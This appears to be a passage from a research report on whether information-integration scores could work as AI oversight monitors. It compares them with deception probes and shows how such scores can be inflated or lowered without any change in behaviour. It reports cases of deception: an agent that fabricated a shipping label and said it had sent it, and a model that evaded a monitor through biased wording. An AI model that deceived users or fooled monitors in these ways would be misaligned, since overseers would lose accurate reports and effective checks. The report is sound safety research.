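In the drug results, raw synergy fell while normalised synergy rose. Both figures are correct, because raw synergy is an amount, while normalised synergy shows whether that amount is unusual for a system with that much information. An oversight alarm based on one measure could go off while the other moved in the safe direction, so a developer has to decide in advance which matters.

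The method has other limits:

- The random systems have to resemble the real one in some meaningful way. Liardi and colleagues admit that nobody knows what a realistic random brain looks like, and the same is true of a transformer.
- The version for time series assumes that each state depends linearly on earlier ones.
- Scores can jump when the quantity is close to zero, because tiny differences then change its position among the random values.
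- A score already near 1 has no room to rise, so it would miss a further increase in synergy.
- Liardi and colleagues leave the extension to ΦID for future work, so the method does not yet apply to the scores that identified a synergistic core.

### Too few samples

The simplest way to estimate probabilities is to count how often each pattern occurs. This works only if the recording is long compared with the number of possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this method on 1,000 samples of independent coin flips, where every additional coin should add 1 bit of entropy. The estimates were accurate for up to about seven coins. Beyond that they were increasingly too low and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because almost every sample was unique.

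By their rule, 800 samples are enough for about seven binary units and 10,000 for about ten, but a single layer of a language model has thousands of units. Goldfeld and colleagues had this problem with a much smaller network and 10,000 test images. Even with only two bins per unit, their estimate was close to its maximum in every layer throughout training.

Estimating probabilities from counts makes entropy estimates too low but usually makes mutual information estimates too high, because chance coincidences look like relationships. Two heads recorded over 100 tokens give 99 transitions from one token to the next. With two bins per head, the pair has 4 possible states and therefore 16 possible transitions. If both series are random, the true mutual information between one token's state and the next is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.07 bits. With four bins per head, there are 256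 possible transitions but still only 99 observed, and the estimate averages about 1.5 bits.

Averaging over many prompts does not remove this error, because it always has the same sign. It tends to inflate synergy in particular, since two sources together have more possible states than either alone. A Gaussian estimate for the same two random series would be too high by only about 0.03 bits, which is a good reason to prefer it if the Gaussian assumption is reasonable. The errors are larger when activations change slowly, because neighbouring tokens then provide less independent evidence.

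Short replies produce larger errors than long ones. A monitor could measure more synergy in a model's ten-word refusals than in its thousand-word essays for this reason alone, and a developer who rewarded high scores could end up rewarding short replies.

### The length of a time step

Measures of how well a system's present state predicts its future state also depend on the time between the two states. Two units that copy each other at every step have a whole-minus-sum Φ of 2 bits. If an analyst records only every second step, each unit has its own value back by the next recording. Each unit's value then perfectly predicts its own next recorded value, and Φ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

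Longer time steps also weaken any relationship that fades with time. If a unit's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one step earlier, its current value carries 1.2 bits about the next one under the Gaussian formula. It carries about 0.3 bits about the value five steps ahead, and less than 0.1 bits about the value ten steps ahead. Persistence alone can raise ΦID's measure of synergy for two unrelated heads, so the size of that false contribution depends partly on the time step.

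Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, tested several time steps on cultures of rat neurons. They stimulated the cultures through 32 electrodes in patterns that depended on two hidden sources, and over 100 sessions the neurons came to respond differently to each source. For every pair of recording electrodes, they averaged the activity over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 milliseconds and replaced each average with 1 if it was above the median and 0 otherwise. They then calculated whole-minus-sum Φ with a correction that adds back the redundancy.

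For each session, Mayama and colleagues reported the window with the highest score, following IIT's principle that integration belongs to the scale at which it is greatest. This score rose in the early sessions and then fell or levelled off. They acknowledge that choosing the highest of several estimates may favour windows where the estimate is too high by chance. The highest of seven independent estimates of the same quantity would be 1.35 standard errors too high on average. The windows here share data, so the effect should be smaller.

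Plotted separately as a check, all seven windows showed a similar rise and fall. This is good evidence that the choice of window did not affect the shape of the curve. It does not show that the amounts agreed, which matters because an alarm threshold depends on the amount. There is also less evidence for the longest windows than there seems to be, because the 163 transitions came from overlapping windows. The recording after each stimulus lasted 290 milliseconds, long enough for only four non-overlapping windows of 64 milliseconds.

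### What changes with tokens

When each token counts as one time step, the length of a step depends on how the model splits text. One model might split a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 25, so the same sentence would count as a different number of steps. This is a problem when comparing models from different developers, but not when comparing saved copies of one model, which normally split text in the same way.

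One token may also be the wrong time step. An attention head can read a token from hundreds of positions earlier, so comparing adjacent tokens might miss the link between a question and its answer. But longer time scales quickly reduce the number of observations. In a 100-token reply, a step of 50 leaves 50 pairs of observations, and averaging over blocks of eight tokens leaves only twelve full blocks. Monitoring at longer time scales therefore needs replies much longer than those in the synergistic-core study.

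Most systems also add noise by picking each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The result for Gaussian systems suggests that changing the temperature could shift the balance between synergy and redundancy even with the same weights. If a system always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the whole reply, and the analyst is again measuring a deterministic network.

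Exact counting would fail in either case, because a head's output length will rarely take exactly the same value twice over 100 tokens. If every value were different, each head would seem to predict everything about the next token's activations, and all the information would look redundant. Any synergy an analyst reports from such a series depends on treating some different activations as the same or assuming a particular distribution.

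### Checks for a monitor

A developer who wants to act on a score could use these checks to find out whether an alarm comes from the model or from the analysis:

- **Fix the settings first.** Choose the bins or distribution, the time step and the temperature before looking at the results, and use the same prompts for every copy of the model.
- **Rescale the activations.** Multiply all the activations of one layer by a constant in the recording. Mutual information should not change, so if the score does, the bins are responsible.
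- **Vary the bins.** Repeat the calculation with at least two other numbers of bins, and with a Gaussian estimate. An alarm deserves more trust if the change has the same direction each time.
- **Vary the time step.** Report several steps separately, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, instead of choosing the highest score.
- **Match the length.** Compare replies with the same number of tokens, and recalculate the score from half of the data. A large difference means that the recording is too short.
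- **Shift the series.** Move one head's series forward by a random number of tokens, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. Like pairing heads from different replies, this shows how much of the score does not depend on cooperation.
- **Report the total information.** A change in synergy may only reflect a more or less predictable reply. Where a suitable null model exists, give the normalised score as well as the raw one.
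- **Repeat the training.** Chelombiev and colleagues trained the same ReLU network from 50 random starting points. In some runs the hidden layers appeared to lose information, in others they gained it, and in others neither happened. A threshold based on one run could therefore raise an alarm over an ordinary difference between runs.

The checks multiply the computation required. Three estimators, four time steps and 100 shifted versions of each series, plus the original, require 1,212 decompositions for every pair of heads. In a model with 300 heads, that is about 54 million per prompt. A developer could run that many for a few saved copies of a model, but hardly for every conversation with a deployed one.

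## Whether the scores tell an overseer more than simpler internal signals

Even if a developer has fixed the parts, the bins and the time step, and a score passes every check, the score is worth adding only if it detects failures that simpler signals miss, or detects them earlier.

### What a score would have to detect

A test needs a named event, cases with a known answer and a simpler signal for comparison:

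| Event | Cases with a known answer | Simpler signal to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Reports that contradict the record of what a model did | A probe |
| Change of objective | Copies of one model trained towards different goals | A probe trained to tell the goals apart |
| Unusual inputs | Prompts from a source absent from the training data | Next-token loss |
| Jump in capability | Saved copies from before and after a model gained a skill | Training loss and test results |

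A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper since June 2025 that appears to test an integration or complexity score against labels of deception or misalignment. Of the six results, the closest was the synergistic-core study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. The search did not cover changes of objective, unusual inputs or jumps in capability, so studies of those may exist. The related evidence is indirect. Early emergence scores helped predict an agent's reward, and synergy varied with accuracy on some hallucination benchmarks.

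### How medicine calibrated a complexity index

The perturbational complexity index, the clinical measure loosely based on integrated information, shows how much work lies between a formula and a usable alarm. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* outlines the calculation:

1. Stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response for 300 milliseconds, in that study with 62 electrodes.
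2. Estimate which places in the cortex produced the response. Write 1 for each place and moment with a statistically significant response, and 0 otherwise.
3. Run a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm on this table of zeros and ones. The algorithm counts the distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the table.
4. Normalise the count.

The usual normalisation is

PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table and H is the entropy of an entry, given the share of ones. A large random table would score about 1. A response that stays in one place produces few patterns, and so does a wave that looks the same everywhere. A high score therefore needs a response that is both widespread and varied. The patient doesn't have to do anything, which matters because, as the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains, a brain injury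 can cut off both perception and movement.

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) reports index values of 0.19 to 0.31 for clearly unconscious patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for patients in a minimally conscious state. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were aware but almost completely paralysed, scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

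In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold using 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could report, sometimes after waking up, whether they had been conscious during the measurement. The threshold, 0.31, separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The team then applied it to 38 minimally conscious and 43 unresponsive patients. The review *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* gives its sensitivity for the minimally conscious group as 94%.

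Another group tested the same threshold on its own patients in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020). Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above it, a sensitivity of 92%, but with so few patients the 95% interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. The study also included 11 unresponsive patients, four of whom scored above the threshold. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Unresponsive patients can't report whether they are conscious, so even a well-calibrated index is hard to check in the patients who need it most.

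Engineers could easily copy the measurement by disturbing a network's activations directly, recording every unit and compressing the result. But they have no equivalent of the 150 volunteers. A volunteer who wakes from anaesthesia can describe the experience, and doctors have good reasons to believe the description. A language model's claim that it was honest can't fill the same role, because its honesty is what is in question.

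The threshold also has to work on networks other than those used to set it. Human brains are similar enough for one threshold to work in different hospitals, but integration scores depend on a network's size and design. None of the integration studies described so far chose a threshold using one set of models and tested it on another.

### What deception probes can do

An integration score would have to do at least as well as probes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the last token of each argument. Its accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% for models with 7 billion or more. It exceeded 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

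Probe accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the network. The synergistic core also lies in the middle layers, so a synergy score taken there would be useful only if it added to what a probe already detects. Boxo and colleagues also found that information about deception was spread across many directions in the activations. They removed the direction the probe had used, trained a new probe and repeated the process. In the two models where deception was most widely represented, they found nearly 100 useful directions before accuracy fell to chance.

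These probes detected deception that the researchers had asked for. Boxo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a model that argues for a wrong answer on request may not intend to mislead anyone. The smaller models were also worse at following the instruction, so their responses may have contained less deception to detect.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using agents that carry out everyday tasks with tools in simulated email, shopping and payment services. In 477 versions of these tasks, something put pressure on the agent, such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. Each had a matching version without the pressure. A language model compared what the agent told the user with the record of the agent's actions.

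In one task, agents had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and said it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Across nine models, the share of runs that the judge considered deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

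To test probes, the researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained classifiers on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. This means that a randomly chosen run with a false claim scored higher than a randomly chosen run without one 97.9% of the time. Detection was much less impressive when the threshold allowed few false alarms:

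| False alarms per neutral turn | False claims detected | Any deception detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The detection rates are for whole runs, but the false-alarm rates are for single turns. Because the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the rate in the left-hand column. At the 2% threshold, 43% of the runs with false claims scored too low to cause an alarm, so the AUROC could not have reached 0.979 if more than about 5% of honest runs had scored above the threshold.

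The probe read the activations of a model processing another agent's transcript, not those of the agent that wrote it, so the result also doesn't show that probes can detect lying from an agent's own internal state. A language-model judge supplied the labels. Of the 39 deceptive runs, 37 contained false claims, which leaves almost no evidence about omissions or evasive wording.

### Why deception is hard to label

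Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to better detectors is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. The same outward behaviour in a language model could resemble either.

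One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some applicants. A researcher labelling the summaries as deceptive or honest cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

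Many existing datasets have two other problems. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so that a false statement is sincere in that context.

Each way around these problems has a drawback. *AgentDecept* counts any materially misleading report as deception, whatever the agent intended, so its labels can be checked but don't separate strategy from habit. Researchers can also look for deceptive intent in a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of late 2025 but not necessarily for later ones. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has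 reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

### What developers use now

This decline has made the need for signals from activations more urgent. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet trust those tools as a main line of defence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

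Integration scores therefore have imperfect competitors. But those competitors have a defined place in working systems, and developers have begun to measure their errors.

### Hidden-state prediction loss

Hidden-state prediction loss is more similar to the integration scores, because it also measures the complexity of activations without labels. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) designed it to detect when a model is doing something more demanding than recalling a memorised answer, as described in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*.

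The usual measure of difficulty, next-token loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Random text has a high next-token loss, yet there is nothing in it for the model to work out. Herrmann and colleagues instead measure how hard it is to predict the model's own internal state. They insert an extra layer that converts the state h at each token into a noisy code z, and the later layers receive only what can be rebuilt from this code. A second component tries to predict each code from the earlier ones. The loss at token t is

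L(t) = D( q(z_t | h_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) )

Here q is the distribution of codes given the actual state, p is the prediction, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The loss is low when the model's next state was predictable and high when it contains something new. Training also penalises next-token loss, which pushes the code to keep information that helps predict later tokens and drop the rest.

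In networks trained from scratch, hidden-state prediction loss distinguished cases that next-token loss did not. The networks processed four kinds of sequence: memorised fragments, the output of familiar automata (simple machines that emit tokens as they move between states), the output of new automata, and random tokens. Next-token loss was lowest for the memorised fragments and highest for the random tokens. Hidden-state prediction loss was high only for the new automata, whose rules the network had to infer as it processed the sequence.

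Herrmann and colleagues then added the layer to Llama 3.2 3B without changing the model's weights. The layer's loss was higher for unfamiliar literature and code than for software licences, simple lists or shuffled words, while next-token loss showed no such pattern. After accounting for next-token loss, the correlation between the layer's loss and complexity was 0.37 for the automata in the earlier experiment. The correlation with the difficulty of mathematics problems in Llama was only 0.079, equivalent to less than 1% of the remaining variation.

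The loss has some of the same weaknesses as the integration scores. It depends on where the extra layer goes, and the team focused on layers 18 to 24 partly because the tasks differed most there. Repeating a random sequence raises the loss, although copying is a simple task. Averaging over tokens is also questionable when replies differ in length.

The larger difficulty for an overseer is knowing whether a rise or a fall in the measure is a bad sign. When the model produced one correct and one incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, the correct one tended to have the higher loss. A sudden rise could therefore mean that a model was planning a deception or that it was solving a problem properly. Herrmann and colleagues did at least check whether their measure added anything to the obvious alternative. Li's comparison of Φ with span representations showed that integration scores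 need the same check.

### Signals that need no labels

The best argument for a score that needs no labels is that the most worrying failures may have no examples yet. A developer can't train a probe on a kind of deception that nobody has seen. If the available labels are wrong, as Smith and colleagues fear, a probe trained on them will learn the wrong thing. An integration score avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels.

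An integration score could be computed without labels, but setting a threshold for it would still require them. Similarly, the formula for the perturbational complexity index uses no information about who is conscious, but the index was not a usable test until Casarotto and colleagues had measured 150 people whose state they knew.

An alarm that doesn't identify a specific problem is also hard to act on. If a probe for false claims goes off, a reviewer can check the model's claims against the record. If synergy rises in layer 20, the reviewer has to search the whole run for any kind of problem, and may stop too early or attribute the rise to something harmless.

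Unlike integration scores, some other signals that need no labelled data have a meaning an overseer can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A better reconstruction means that the description carries more useful information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so. The training does not require the descriptions to be accurate, so the team checked these cases with other methods.

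Single units can serve as detectors too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who wants a signal without labels can therefore choose a unit that indicates a particular topic. To tell an overseer more, an integration score would have to catch something that these methods miss.

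### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is bad, and that a signal detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

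Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, which is about 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

If half of the cases were positive, as is roughly true of the patient groups in studies of the perturbational complexity index, 95% of the same signal's alarms would be correct. In the *AgentDecept* probe test, 11% of the runs contained false claims, and at that rate 69% of the alarms would be correct. A developer who relied on either figure would greatly overestimate the share of correct alarms on ordinary traffic, where positive cases are much rarer.

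A signal with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. Reviewers would examine 5,085 runs instead of 100,000 and miss only 10 bad ones. If a second check had the same accuracy and made unrelated errors, 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, making about 24% of the alarms real. If both checks were triggered by the same harmless feature, such as a long reply, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

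Integration scores are hard to use at either stage of this arrangement. They take too much computation for a first filter, which has to run on everything. Computing them only for suspicious runs, as a second check, is more practical, but by then another model can read the full transcript, so the score would have to provide information that a careful reader could not get from it.

### How to make a fair comparison

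*AgentDecept* offers a good starting point for a direct test, because its labels come from what agents did and its tasks have matched versions. An experimenter would need an agent whose activations are available, and could proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent many times on each task under pressure. Label the runs from the execution record, and keep uncertain cases separate.
2. Compare honest and deceptive runs with the same prompt and the same pressure. If the comparison were between tasks with and without pressure, a score could succeed by detecting the extra message. The versions without pressure can serve as an additional check for false alarms.
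3. Use the same number of tokens from every run, ending just before the agent's report to the user. This prevents short recordings from inflating synergy and tests whether the score gives any warning. Length is a real risk here, because some kinds of pressure made certain agents' runs much longer without making them especially deceptive.
4. Record the average size of the activations in each layer. A score that merely follows their size should add nothing once the predictor includes this number.
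5. Train a baseline predictor on length, activation size, next-token loss, hidden-state prediction loss and the output of a probe. Add the integration score and count how many more deceptive runs the predictor catches at the same rate of false alarms. Repeat this with a score calculated from mismatched pairs of heads, which should bring no improvement if cooperation between heads is what matters.
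6. Keep all versions of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. The 477 versions come from only 257 original tasks, so a random split would let the predictor recognise a task it had already seen. Reserve one kind of pressure and one model for a final test.
7. Fix the threshold before the final test and count false alarms per run.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing probe test. With 37 positive runs, a detection rate of 57% has a 95% interval of about 41% to 71%, so a gain of ten percentage points could easily be chance. Estimating a detection rate near 90% to within five points takes about 140 deceptive runs. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms affect fewer than one honest run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 honest runs with no alarms.

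## Whether training can raise or lower the scores without changing behaviour

A score that did well in such a comparison could still become unreliable once training affects it. A developer might reward a high score. A developer might instead penalise the score, directly or by discarding every model that sets off an alarm. The score might also change as a side effect of training for something else. In all three cases, the overseer needs to know whether the score can change while behaviour stays the same.

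### Lowering Φ by removing feedback

A recurrent network feeds some of its signals back to earlier units, so its past affects its next step. "Unfolding" such a network means building one copy of it for every time step. The first copy processes the first input and passes its state to the second copy, which processes the second input, and so on. The chain gives the same outputs as the original, but its Φ is zero because signals travel in only one direction. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used unfolding to argue that theories like IIT are either false or untestable, since no experiment on a system's behaviour could distinguish the two versions.

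Unfolding a network that runs for 1,000 steps requires 1,000 copies of it. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) describes a feed-forward system that is no larger than the original. Its states and transitions match the original's one to one.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a device must light a lamp on every fourth step and counts the steps with two units, A and B.

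- In the first design, A takes B's value and B takes the opposite of A's value. Starting from 00, the device goes through 01, 11 and 10 and then returns to 00. The lamp is on in state 10.
- In the second design, B flips at every step and A flips whenever B is 1. The device goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The lamp is on in state 11.

Nobody who watched only the lamp could tell which design was inside. But in the second design A has no effect on B, so cutting the connection from A to B loses nothing:

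| Score | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| φs (IIT 4.0, in ibits) | 2 | 0 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 2 | 1 |
| Persistent synergy (MMI) | 2 | 1 |
| Causal density | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated synergy (MMI) | 1 | 1 |

*Values in bits except where stated, with all four states equally likely.*

φs drops to zero for the pair, although IIT 4.0 could still count B as a tiny entity by itself, because B acts on itself. The scores that need only a recording fall by half or do not change. The argument therefore applies fully to IIT's own quantities and only partly to the scores that researchers compute from activations.

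IIT's supporters accept that systems with the same behaviour can differ in Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that feed-forward networks are not conscious. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, call behaviour an essential tool for studying consciousness, but reject the assumption that science should account only for objective properties. This may be a good defence of the theory, but it confirms that Φ can change without a change in behaviour.

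### Editing a transformer's scores

A transformer's layers already pass signals in one direction, so unfolding them would change nothing. But other edits can alter the scores of attention heads without changing the model's outputs. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, so a developer could replace one head with two copies that each add half of its vector. The sum would be the same, but the lengths of the two copies' vectors would be perfectly correlated, making the copies as redundant as possible.

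A developer could also give a layer two extra heads that always write opposite vectors. The vectors cancel, so the model's answers stay the same, but both heads enter the synergy-redundancy ranking. The developer could make the lengths of these vectors follow many different patterns in the text, and adding enough of these heads would change the average scores of all the other heads.

There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce heads that cancel each other, but the edits show that networks that behave the same can have different scores. Any reliable link between behaviour and scores must therefore come from how networks are usually trained, and a change in the training method could break it.

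### Raising Φ with simple calculations

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014) makes the opposite argument, that a very simple system can have an enormous Φ. His main example is a system that holds a list of n numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. The system treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces it with the polynomial's values at n points, keeping only the remainders after division by p. For example, the list (3, 2) represents 3 + 2x, which equals 5 when x is 1 and 7 when x is 2, so the new list is (5, 7). CD and DVD players use similar calculations to correct errors.

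Aaronson used an early form of Φ, which adds the information that part A can send to part B to the information that B can send to A. In the polynomial system, each part influences the other as much as its size allows, whichever way one cuts the list:

Φ(A, B) = 2 × (size of the smaller part) × log₂ p

The rule for choosing a cut divides the information shared across it by the size of the smaller part, which always gives 2 log₂ p. All the cuts tie, so Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. To break the tie, Aaronson had the system calculate only half of the numbers and write each one twice. Φ is then exactly (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information the system can hold. He notes that, ironically, he had to reduce the mixing of information to guarantee a high score. He estimates that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

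Aaronson argues that sparse connections are enough if they form an expander graph, in reply to the objection that a real circuit could not connect every number to every other. In an expander graph, each unit has only a few connections, but every group of units connects to a larger group. A network of simple XOR gates wired this way integrates information very well. Aaronson also argues that the system could repeat its calculation indefinitely, using each output as the next input, in reply to the objection that a calculation that runs once has no feedback.

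In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi told him the formula he had used was outdated, but agreed that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious. Tononi said the same of XOR gates in a flat square grid. Φ for such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. A single line of gates has a small Φ however long it is.

Tononi defends IIT by arguing that theories should be tested against facts, not common sense. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the modules of the cerebellum have few connections to one another. Aaronson finds this defence inconsistent. He argues that if we cannot rely on intuition to judge that a grid is unconscious, we cannot rely on it to judge that the cerebellum is unconscious either. He compares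 IIT to a thermometer that people would replace because it shows boiling water as colder than ice.

An overseer does not have to settle that dispute, because both men agree that a circuit can have a high Φ without doing anything intelligent. How far this applies to other scores depends on their formulas. Whole-minus-sum Φ gives the polynomial system the same values for every cut if the starting numbers are random. But the pairwise scores used on language models would be zero for any list of four or more numbers, because two of the numbers carry no information about their own next values while the rest are random. A developer could still raise pairwise scores by adding idle memory, because two unconnected units that each store a random bit get 2 bits of persistent synergy under MMI, as calculated earlier.

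### Φ as a side effect of evolution

Experiments can show whether selection changes the scores in practice. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, evolved simple simulated agents to cross a maze. Each agent had six sensors, two outputs that controlled its movement and four internal units, all binary. The maze was a series of walls with one door in each. A signal in each doorway showed the direction of the next door but vanished once the agent left, so a good agent had to remember it.

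The experimenters ran evolution 64 times, with 300 agents and 50,000 generations in each run. They selected agents only for their performance in the maze. Φ rose anyway, and the runs that ended with better agents also ended with higher Φ:

| Measure | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Φ of the most integrated group of units | 0.937 |
| Φ across the atomic partition | 0.784 |
| Correlation among units at one moment | 0.776 |
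| Information from sensors to next movement | 0.63 |
| Information from the whole network's state to its next state | 0.335 |

This is the strongest relationship between an integration score and performance among the studies described here. It is consistent with the unfolding argument, because an agent with only four internal units has no room for a copy of itself at every time step, so feedback is the easiest way for it to retain information.

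Agents that used the doorway signal mostly scored above 70% of the maximum, and the others below about 60%, so a measure that detected only this one bit of memory would correlate well with performance. Edlund and colleagues' Φ is also a form of stochastic interaction, which counts a shared input as integration, so some of its rise could have come from more units responding to the same sensors.

### Selecting for the score itself

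Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, went further and made such scores part of the selection. Their agents either caught small falling blocks while avoiding large ones, or produced a sequence of zeros and ones that was as unpredictable as possible. The fitness of an agent was

fitness = 1.1^performance × (score / maximum score + 1)

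Schossau and colleagues tried eight scores as bonuses to an agent's fitness, each in 128 runs of 10,000 generations. A perfect score doubles the agent's fitness, which is worth about seven more correct decisions out of 80 in the block task. Rewarding Φ across the atomic partition improved evolution in both tasks. They suggest that this reward preserves mutations that are useless at first but become useful later. Rewarding a longer genome or longer paths through the network also helped in both tasks, and these measures take much less computation.

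They then selected agents for one score alone, and every score rose. In the task of producing unpredictable sequences, selecting for Φ improved performance only very slightly, and selecting for the other scores had no substantial effect. This is direct evidence that selection can raise an integration score with almost no gain in performance. It also helps to explain the earlier result. Φ and performance rose together when Edlund and colleagues selected for performance, but that does not mean they will rise together when someone selects for Φ.

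Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm*, searched for networks with high Φ, as defined in IIT 3.0, without giving the networks a task. They generated random networks of two to five units and kept the one with the highest Φ. Random networks had an average Φ of about 0.05 with three units, 0.17 with four and 0.33 with five. The best network they found had a Φ of 3.17. They had to rely on random sampling because changing a single entry in a transition matrix can leave the network without a valid Φ. The calculation was too slow for them to test six units. At present, exact Φ takes too much computation to optimise in large models or to use for monitoring them.

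### Objectives that training can follow directly

Other integration scores change smoothly when a network's weights change, so the usual training methods can increase them step by step. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) gave every unit in a network's hidden layer its own objective made of terms from partial information decomposition (PID). Each unit received information from three sources, which were the image, the correct label and the outputs of other units in its layer. PID has 18 terms for three sources, and the researchers gave each term a positive or negative weight in the objective.

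The obvious objective rewards information that the image and the label share but the neighbouring units do not already carry. With 100 hidden units, accuracy on handwritten digits was 92.8%. Letting a search algorithm choose the weights raised it to 94.9%. With 2,000 units, the network reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary training.

The best weights rewarded some kinds of redundancy and penalised others, along with certain kinds of synergy. On a harder set of images, some of the most important terms were different. High synergy is therefore not a general sign of a well-trained unit, and rewarding it everywhere could make a network worse. These objectives apply to individual units, so they don't show what would happen if a single score were optimised for a whole language model.

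In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find a simplified description of a system, such as the course of an epidemic, that has high effective information. The score can rise without any change in the system, as in one example where grouping seven of a system's eight states into one raises effective information from 0.55 bits to 1 bit. Directly maximising the score leads to trivial solutions. For instance, a description that flips between two values at every step has perfect effective information but may have nothing to do with the data.

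Yang and colleagues prevented this by also requiring the simplified description to predict the data to within a fixed error. The resulting models made better predictions in conditions they had not trained on. Effective information also rose, though more slowly, in a version trained only to reduce its prediction error, which is another case of a score changing as a side effect. A developer could similarly combine an integration score with tests of behaviour, but the tests would constrain only the behaviour they covered. Riedl and Rosas report that an emergence score can also serve as a training objective, so the same precaution would apply to it.

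### A language model trained on intrinsic information

In the most relevant experiment, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026, *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*) rewarded a language model for a quantity taken from IIT. They turned the model's replies into a transition matrix using much the same method as Li, with a few on-off units per token. For every token, they calculated the intrinsic information that its state specifies about the next state and about the previous one, and added the two. The reward included the sum over all tokens and a point for a correct answer.

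In IIT, intrinsic information is calculated before the system is divided into parts, so a reward based on it does not measure integration. Akbari and colleagues also tried Φ itself as the reward, but computing it limited them to three units. In those trials, replies became shorter in most settings, but training on accuracy alone shortened them more.

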